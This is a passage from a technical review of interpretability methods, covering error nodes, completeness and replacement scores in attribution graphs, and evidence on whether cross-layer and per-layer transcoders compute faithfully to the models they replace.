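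In the worked example above, the target feature received 21% of its input from an error node, 11% from a token and 68% from features A and B. Treat this feature as the output, and suppose that A and B also receive 21% of their input from error nodes and the rest from tokens. Every node then has 79% of its input explained, so the completeness score is 0.79. The replacement score is lower, because it also counts the errors behind A and B:

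$$0.107 + 0.679 \times 0.786 \approx 0.64$$

The first term is the token's direct share, and the second is the share that reaches a token through A or B. Adding another layer of features with the same error share would lower the replacement score further but leave completeness at 0.79.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example, a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". These are the values before pruning removes any nodes:

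| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement score is much lower for the per-layer transcoders, probably because their paths are longer and give errors more places to enter. Across the 260 prompts used to evaluate graphs, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also helped more than any other change in method. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns. Even so, error nodes account for 39% of the influence on the output in the better of the two "telephone" graphs.

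Pruning removes more of the explanation, and the removed nodes then count as errors in the scores. Cutting the number of nodes tenfold typically lowers completeness by about 20%. For the acronym prompt, pruned at several thresholds, the completeness score was 0.87 for the largest graph, 0.70 for the default graph of 55 nodes, and 0.58 for the smallest.

The diagrams in published case studies usually show even less. Ameisen and colleagues draw them from the parts of the pruned graph they find most noteworthy, and deliberately don't score the result. The diagrams omit dull but necessary parts, such as features marking that a prompt is a maths problem, so a reader can't tell from a diagram how much of the model's answer it accounts for.

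High scores would not guarantee a good explanation either, because both scores count every feature as explained, even if its label is vague or wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to match a feature's precise behaviour, which they consider another major source of error. In arithmetic, they could plot a feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the plots exposed numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as a general feature for sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

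### Newer figures from image models

Studies of image models have reported closer agreement between the original model and a version with its MLPs replaced. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises icons for abstract concepts such as "angry". When they replaced all 12 MLPs in the vision part of CLIP with transcoders, its top label stayed the same for 90.2% of the images.

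This is much higher than 50%, but the tests differ. CLIP's predictions came from a limited list of concept labels, whereas a language model's can come from its whole vocabulary. The language-model test also excluded confident predictions. The CLIP transcoders were also far less sparse. Each kept 1,024 features active to match an MLP output with only 768 entries. Using that many features makes a close match much easier to reach, but it also makes the full computation much harder to read.

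CLIP's accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, although its top label changed on almost a tenth of the images. Some of the changes must have turned wrong answers into right ones or into different wrong answers, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a replacement gives the same answers as the original model.

The circuits that Ding and colleagues traced run from the image embedding to the output label and have no error nodes, so they leave out the variance in the MLP outputs that the CLIP transcoders failed to explain, about 8% on average. A separate test showed that the traced features were important but not enough on their own. Keeping a traced circuit nearly restored the label's score once the researchers added back about 3–4% of the highly active features outside it. A random circuit of the same size failed to do this even with all the outside features restored.

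*DifFRACT* tests replacement in FLUX.1[schnell], where errors can build up over four denoising steps as well as across layers. It replaces 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks and leaves the later blocks unchanged. Over 512 prompts, the final latents (the compressed form of an image, before the model decodes it into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with those of the original model. The images kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A cosine similarity can't be converted into a rate of agreement, so this result can't be ranked against the other two.

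The researchers then added the error terms back at one denoising step at a time, and the similarity rose to between 0.985 and 1.000. As with language models, adding the error terms back guarantees this agreement, apart from small rounding errors that later steps can amplify.

The share of error in the *DifFRACT* graphs depends strongly on whether the target feature is in the image stream or the text stream. For targets in the image stream, features supplied 46% of the input in the pruned graph and error nodes supplied 30%. The rest came from the input embeddings or was removed by thresholding and pruning. For targets in the text stream, features supplied 84%. This is consistent with the transcoders' normalised reconstruction error, which was 4–30% in the image stream and only about 0.1–1.1% in the text stream.

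Imperfect transcoders cause only part of the error in these graphs. To limit computation, the *DifFRACT* software stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100, and adds the contributions of unexplored features to the error nodes. A longer search could reduce this part of the error without changing the transcoders.

### What the error terms may contain

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionary size, because a CLT has a limited number of features and so misses some concepts. In the 18-layer model, larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error at a roughly constant L0. But a CLT with 30 million features still had an error of 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The SAE experiments by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark suggest that some of the error in SAEs is not a sparse sum of directions. If the same is true of transcoders, larger dictionaries will not remove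 that part of their error.

There is also evidence that error terms affect the model's behaviour. When Marks and his co-authors built circuits from SAE features, they found that removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs damaged the model's behaviour far more than removing those of the MLP and attention SAEs.

This result shows that the model depends on the residual-stream errors, but it does not show what those errors contain. Later features get some of their input from earlier errors, so removing an error can also switch off features that the dictionary does describe. The damage from removing errors is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts the dictionary has missed.

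Setting CLT features to zero was often not enough to change the model's output meaningfully, so Ameisen and colleagues had to push them to negative multiples of their original activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even when the features have the roles shown in the graph. Some of the same information may therefore pass through the error terms or through features outside the chosen group. Until researchers can tell these possibilities apart, an error node shows where an explanation is missing but gives little guidance on how to find it.

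### Why attention moves the information

An attribution graph would leave out part of the computation even if its transcoders had no reconstruction error, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". They chose case studies in which attention was not the crucial part of the computation.

Attribution graphs can leave out a step even in a very simple behaviour. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier word "Sally" directly to features that promote "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy. Earlier research on small models had already explained this step. Certain attention heads look for a previous occurrence of the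 current word, here "Aunt", and copy the word that came after it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph could therefore count as a step backwards.

The same gap matters more when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked it in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" contained a feature active on tokens that follow "(B)", and other paths that promoted the letter, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. At that point, they could only guess how the features direct attention.

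*DifFRACT* has the same limitation in image generation. When prompted with "a room without a cat", FLUX usually draws a cat. Features for emptiness are active in the text stream, but they seem to have little effect on the image. Amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text-stream features for the cat removed it from all 80 images. In the blocks the researchers traced, the text and image streams exchange information only through attention. The graphs can therefore help locate the failure between the two streams, but they can't explain why the model attends as it does.

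In principle, researchers can extend attribution to attention patterns. An attention head scores an earlier token position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the normalised residual streams at the two positions, the score before scaling is

$$s = x_q^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,x_k$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of feature contributions, so the score splits into a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a pair might consist of a feature for "Aunt" at the current position and a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" at the earlier one.

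If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also share one function, so studying them separately could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that training dictionaries on attention layers, or replacing those layers completely, could make the results easier to read. Other researchers had already trained SAEs on attention outputs and passed features through the query and key matrices to explain attention patterns. Neuronpedia added attention tracing in 2026, so some attribution graphs now help explain attention patterns too.

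### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that another feature has suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for familiar people or facts suppress the "can't answer" features, which push the model to decline a question. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

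A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph, but it is hard to choose among tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known and invented people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. Researchers can then find features that are inactive on one prompt but active on the other. This works when the researcher can construct a suitable pair, but it makes the method less able to reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for.

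*DifFRACT* shows that tracing suppression can be useful. In the graph of a feature for cats, the researchers found a text-stream feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative edges. They suspected that this feature was a suppressor that kept cat features inactive when the prompt asked for a dog. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 generations but produced a cat in only one. Inverting the suppressor alone never produced a cat. When the researchers did both, 36.1% of the generations showed a cat. The combined intervention used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution exactly. The suppressor could appear in a graph only after the researchers had chosen the cat feature as a target.

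Some tracing methods exclude inhibition altogether. Ding and colleagues keep only positive edges, so their circuits leave out any contribution a feature makes by suppressing a competing answer.

### Mechanisms shared across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and the same behaviour can produce a different graph on another prompt. In image generation, the graph can also change with the random starting noise. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", *DifFRACT* reports weak contributions from red features in the graph for the blue region. Amplifying those features turned the cup red for three of five random seeds. For the other two, the red features were missing from the graph, and the same intervention coloured the background instead.

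The fixed connections between transcoder features were meant to give a more general account, but interference obscures them. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.

Narrow features make it still harder to generalise from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Grouping similar features by hand can hide this on a single prompt, but a different set of features may be active on the next one. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error behind charge 2, but they seem to divide a shared mechanism among more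 features.

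## Whether the replacement computes the way the model does

A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still give a false account of the model, because it could reach the right output by different steps. Error nodes in an attribution graph mark where an explanation stops, but nothing in the graph shows whether the steps differ. The computation view depends on mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the transcoder matches the model's steps as well as its outputs.

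### A risk that SAEs did not carry

If an SAE's features are readable and reconstruct an activation accurately, they are a valid description of what the activation contains, though they may be awkward units for understanding the model's next step. A transcoder describes that step and can describe it incorrectly. An SAE can't make this error because it only reconstructs the activation.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms. Two programs can sort every list correctly by quite different methods, so studying one to learn how the other works would mislead a person. The difference matters most on unusual inputs, because two mechanisms that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, admits underestimating how radical the move from SAEs to transcoders was.

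Olah separates this worry from a second one, whether a transcoder describes a mechanism in the simplest way. For instance, a dictionary might approximate one continuous quantity with many separate features. That makes the model harder to understand, but what a researcher learns is still true. An unfaithful transcoder can lead a researcher to believe something false, so Olah considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem.

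A transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because it replaces one MLP at a time, has a single nonlinear step, and must match the true output at every layer. Olah suggests that if two sorting programs had to match each other's memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and reconstructing every layer's output will similarly limit the differences, but they acknowledge that neither guarantees a faithful transcoder.

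### A feature for one repeated input

The note describes a small experiment in which this protection fails. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and to have low confidence in all its claims. The experiment is useful because its true mechanism is known exactly.

The true layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

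In the training data, each entry is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the true neurons almost exactly.

Olah then makes one input appear again and again, the point $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$. The true layer does nothing special with it. Three neurons respond, one for each of the first three entries. But the transcoder grows a new feature for this input alone, which adds the following to its output:

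$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, when $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, $p \cdot x = 3$ on the repeated point, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes exactly $p$, which is correct. The tanh penalty comes close to counting active features, so it is about a third as large for this solution as for one that uses three features. The reconstruction error on $p$ is zero either way, so training favors the solution with the smaller penalty.

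On other inputs, the new feature behaves quite differently from the true layer:

| First three entries of the input | Output of the true layer | Output of the new feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder still has a feature for each of the three entries, but training has rotated these features so that they are inactive on $p$. They can still activate on ordinary inputs, so the average error can stay low.

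This happened when the repeated point made up only 5% of the data. It required both repetition in the data and a penalty on active features, and the product of the two determined whether the feature appeared.

Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and standard notices. Language models very likely memorise some of them, and a transcoder feature for a passage the model has memorised would be faithful. A researcher who finds a feature for a repeated passage can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

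### Matching the Jacobian

The middle row of the table suggests a way to detect the false feature. Reducing the first entry should change only the first output, but with the new feature it changes all three. The Jacobian records such responses, since each of its entries gives the change in one output for a small change in one input. At the repeated point, the parts of the two Jacobians that concern the first three entries are

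$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs agree perfectly at this point, but the reasons for them don't. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss for the difference between the two matrices:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

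This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a real model would take far too much computation. But the penalty equals an average over random directions $v$, up to a constant $K$:

$$K\;\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

Each term compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to one small change in the input, and calculating it takes little compute. In the example, changing the first entry moves the MLP's output in proportion to (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's in proportion to (1, 1, 1), a squared difference of 2. Summing over the three entries gives the full 6.

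Comparing Jacobians is better than comparing weights directly, because many different sets of weights describe the same layer. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer sums the product of each active neuron's output and input weights, so it is the same for all these versions. It also reflects which neurons are active together.

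With the penalty, the feature for the repeated point disappeared, but the features for its three entries remained slightly rotated.

Olah doesn't claim that this is the right solution for real models, and describes two difficulties. One is that a transcoder could get around an L1 penalty by learning features with very large weights and very negative biases. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to the penalty, but they would still change the Jacobian. The tanh penalty helps because it penalizes weakly active features at a level closer to that for strongly active ones.

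The second difficulty is superposition. Suppose a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that each also help represent other concepts. When this concept is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to show one strong direction for the concept itself and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten would be copying interference. Transcoders should therefore match the Jacobian more closely, but not perfectly, and it is unclear how close the match should be. This makes it hard to interpret low scores such as the alignment of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured between a per-layer transcoder and its MLP.

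### Two steps that become one

Cross-layer transcoders can depart from the model's computation in more ways than per-layer ones, because they can compute a late layer's output from features read at much earlier layers. In the sorting comparison, the memory can be correct after every step even if no step follows from the one before.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network in which exactly this happens. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

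$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b) \;\mathrm{AND}\; (c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so the algorithm is known. Four neurons in layer 0 do the XOR step:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in layer 1 then does the AND step, using only those results:

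$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Three of the sixteen possible inputs show how it works:

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e+f+g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 (both XORs true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 (one true) |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 (neither true) |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all sixteen inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a layer-1 feature. Instead, eight layer-0 features acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding results.

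Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, and they kept the two steps. The layer-1 transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was true.

A graph built from the CLT would run from the inputs straight to the answer, skipping the intermediate results. It would therefore wrongly predict the effect of erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ between the two layers. The real network can then no longer produce a true answer, but the CLT's answer would not change, because the features that write it read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

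The CLT learned a shortcut even though the training data covered every valid input and the CLT had to reconstruct each layer separately. These were the two protections that Ameisen and colleagues hoped for.

### Whether the shortcut matters if the answers are right

Readers of an earlier version of the work raised objections online. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the real network's, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This reader considered an unfaithful circuit a problem only if it leads to false predictions about new inputs.

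For example, the suggested test could use $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. Then $e = 2$ and the other intermediate results are zero, so the real network gives $i = 1$, although $c$ XOR $d$ is false. Training on the sixteen valid inputs doesn't determine what the CLT would do on this input. A per-layer transcoder is more likely to make the same mistake as the network, because it also adds up the intermediate results.

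Lange welcomed the idea in a reply but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as getting new inputs right. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their outputs would be the same, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

Another reader pointed out that one layer is enough to compute this function, and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses only one. The reply was that people train CLTs to learn how a model solves a task, and this model takes two steps. This seems right for the usual aims of interpretability. A researcher who wants to know whether a model calculates a sum or recalls it gains little from a tool that can show calculation as recall.

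### Why the training loss favours shortcuts

The shortcut was also cheaper under the CLT's own loss. The sparsity penalty for a feature depends on the length of all its write directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer, the joined vector has length 1. If it writes such a vector to four layers, the length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 2$$

Writing to four times as many layers only doubles the length, whereas four separate features would have a combined length of 4. The tanh function then narrows the gap further. With the constant $c$ and the activation both set to 1 for illustration, the penalties are:

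| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to four layers | tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 |
| Four features that write to one layer each | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 |

Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers adds very little to the sparsity penalty, much less than computing an intermediate result and then activating a new feature to use it.

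Shortcuts in a real model may require a very large dictionary, because a shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same function. But the penalty depends on how many features are active, not on the size of the dictionary, so a large lookup table can still incur little penalty if only a few of its entries are active at once. Lange and colleagues concede that lookup tables may become infeasible with many more than sixteen possible inputs. A CLT might then have to keep the intermediate steps.

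They suggest changing the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of the write directions separately. In the example, the length for four layers would then be 4 instead of 2. They had not tested this, but one commenter had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. This may be partly because tanh flattens out for large inputs. In the example, the change raises the penalty only from tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 to tanh(4) ≈ 1.00.

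Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, say five. A CLT could still skip steps within that range but could no longer jump from the first layer to the last. Training would also take less compute, since the number of decoder matrices would grow linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. Lange and colleagues hadn't systematically tested this idea either.

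Shortcuts could also inflate a CLT's replacement score, because shorter paths tend to score higher. The CLT's large lead on the "telephone" prompt may therefore come partly from merging repeated features and partly from leaving out real steps, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

### Signs of the same shift in language models

No one has a list of the steps a language model actually takes, so the evidence for language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues, who call their evidence preliminary, reasoned that if cross-layer transcoders favour shortcuts, early layers should contribute disproportionately.

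The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with 10,000 features per layer. They tuned both to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer on average. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders together on one summed loss, as a CLT requires, so neither the activations nor the joint training explains the difference.

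They then used existing dictionaries to trace several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, including memorised passages, sentences written for the test and ordinary internet text. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the model's top prediction, whereas nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is weaker than the one in GPT-2 because different groups trained the two dictionaries, so other differences in training may have affected the result.

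The shortcut theory predicts both findings. But a CLT working as intended would also shift activity towards early layers, because it merges repeated features. This merging hides no new step in the computation when the repeats only amplify a concept. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer in many models, so the model has to keep amplifying a concept for later layers to read it.

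The Copenhagen prompt shows how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If these interactions also occur in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues write, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt.

### Two accounts of a software licence

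The MIT licence, used for much open-source software, gives permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B completes the phrase with "sell". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got a different explanation from each.

The per-layer graph contains two groups of features late in the model. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they give "sell" a probability close to 100%. According to this graph, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and its memory of the licence adds a correction.

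The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" and one for the commas in this particular list. But these connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found nothing in the graph that corresponds to the verb-list features. According to this graph, the model recites the licence from memory.

To check whether the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. When they steered the features negatively on the licence, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had invented, which the model could not have memorised.

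This is good evidence that the CLT graph leaves out something about verb form that is present in Gemma-2-2B and affects its prediction. But the features missed almost half of the test lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" is only an approximate label. Lange and colleagues also accept that the CLT might be right about the main mechanism and that the per-layer transcoders might have introduced intermediate steps of their own.

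A commenter thought the case showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features and that more case studies were under way. One example can't settle this, since the graph looks the same whether a CLT misses a feature because its dictionary is too small or because the loss made the feature unnecessary.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

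The best evidence for the replacement models comes from interventions on the original model. In most case studies, researchers intervene on features from the graph, but this can't reveal a step that the replacement skips. Suppose a researcher working on the XOR network removes the output of the CLT's feature for the input 1, −1, 1, −1. The true answer disappears, as the graph implies it should. But the graph's mechanism is still wrong, and the researcher can't test the missing step because the graph has no node for it.

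In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's new predictions and the old ones. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The paths through other features therefore contain information about a feature's effect that its direct edge lacks.

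They next compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Rankings by the two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports the graphs, but the comparison uses only the size of each effect, so a feature that inhibits another in the original model but excites it in the graph could still count as a success.

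The most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same small change in both, held attention fixed, and compared how the change spread through the later layers. They tried changes in random directions, changes along features' read directions, and changes to earlier features, which they considered the most realistic.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the true effect, a cosine of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. So one layer on, the replacement model seems to get the size of the effect roughly right, and most of the error is in its direction.

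Agreement worsened steadily over the following layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model recalculates them after the change.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but the direction of their effects was slightly less faithful, and the size of their effects became wrong faster. This is evidence from a real language model that reducing reconstruction error (charge 2) doesn't necessarily make the replacement more faithful to the model's computation.

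The same test gives some reason to doubt that shortcuts are the main problem. It should detect a shortcut, because changing a skipped intermediate result would affect the original model but not the replacement. If shortcuts caused most of the disagreement, per-layer transcoders should have done clearly better than CLTs, but their cosine similarities were broadly similar. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, though in the largest ones errors built up slightly faster after several layers. These averages cover many features and layers, so shortcuts could still matter in particular circuits.

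Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be much more faithful in detail. For charge 4 (representation without computation), the tests support using a graph as a source of hypotheses about what happens over a few layers. They give much less support to a long chain of steps that nobody has tested link by link.

### Features that write far ahead

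Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the weights of two open CLTs, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Llama-3.2-1B. For each feature, they calculated how much of its output goes to later layers:

$$\text{cross-layer ratio} = \frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \lVert W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \lVert W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer where the feature reads, and each $W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ is the feature's write direction for layer $\ell'$. A feature that writes equally to its own layer and three later ones has a ratio of 3/4. The researchers compared this ratio with how closely the feature's read direction matches that of the most similar neuron in the same layer.

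In all eight plotted layers, four from each model, features that wrote more to later layers resembled the neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Features unlike any neuron generally had ratios above 0.8, and late layers had a distinct group of neuron-like features with ratios around 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model. They draw on their finding that, in per-layer transcoders, most of the agreement with the MLP's computation comes from features that match neurons. If the same holds for cross-layer transcoders, the features that rely most on cross-layer writing are the least trustworthy.

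But the correlation could also arise if the features were perfectly faithful. CLTs are meant to capture concepts that several layers build up together, and a feature for such a concept would write to many layers and wouldn't closely resemble any one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test the CLT features by intervention, so both explanations remain possible.

Lange and colleagues propose an experiment that could decide between these two possibilities. Blocking what one layer passes to the next should leave the behaviour largely intact if the layers only add to the same concept, but should destroy it if a later layer depends on an intermediate result from an earlier one. This was easy to test in the XOR network because every value had its own direction. In a language model, a researcher first has to find the direction of the intermediate result, which a CLT may have left out. Per-layer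 transcoders can provide candidates, as they did with the verb-list features in the licence.

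## The comparison with the model's own neurons

An MLP's own neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The case for a learned dictionary therefore depends on neurons being much harder to work with.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with a baseline of thresholded neurons, which sets weakly active neurons to zero. At the same sparsity, the baseline was worse both at reconstructing the MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on Gemma-3-4B and got the same result. The fraction of variance unexplained for the thresholded neurons was above 1, which means they approximated the MLP's output less accurately than always guessing the average output would have.

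This shows that a few neurons can't replace a whole MLP if a researcher simply switches off the rest. It leaves open whether a few neurons can explain a particular behaviour.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with subject-verb agreement, a task that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE circuits. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

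They measured the behaviour as the difference $m$ between the logits of the right verb and the wrong one. The circuit faithfulness score is the share of this difference that a circuit $C$ preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average difference in the intact model. For $m(C)$, the researchers hold every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and for $m(\varnothing)$ they hold all neurons at their averages. They also calculate how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate the circuit itself, which should be close to 0. They call this measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score for attribution graphs.

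Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. A circuit that preserves 3.8 points of that gap has a faithfulness of 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves a gap of 0.2 points, the completeness is 0.05.

Neurons became competitive with SAE features after the researchers made two changes to the usual method. They first used the neurons themselves, before the output projection, instead of the entries of the MLP's output vector, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The neurons were still somewhat behind SAE features, so the researchers also replaced integrated gradients, the usual way of scoring each unit's importance, with a rule called RelP.

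### How RelP assigns credit

Both rules multiply a change in a neuron's activation $v$ by a gradient:

$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair. The difficulty is that the gradient changes as the activation changes. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and the estimates can still be noisy in a deep model.

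RelP takes one gradient in a simplified model. As in the local replacement model described earlier, attention patterns and normalisation factors stay at their recorded values. The remaining nonlinearity is in the MLP. In Llama and most other recent open models, each neuron multiplies two quantities that it reads from the input $x$:

$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{gate,i}\cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{up,i}\cdot x$$

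In Llama, $\phi(g_i)$ is $g_i$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP treats that factor as a constant, so the neuron becomes a product of two linear functions.

Multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the output of such a product. Suppose the input is a single number, $x = 3$, with $g = x$, $u = 2x$ and a frozen factor of 1. The neuron's activation is $2x^2 = 18$. The gradient is $4x = 12$, and multiplying it by the input gives 36. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. Otherwise, credit would double at each MLP, and a path through ten MLPs would appear about a thousand times too important.

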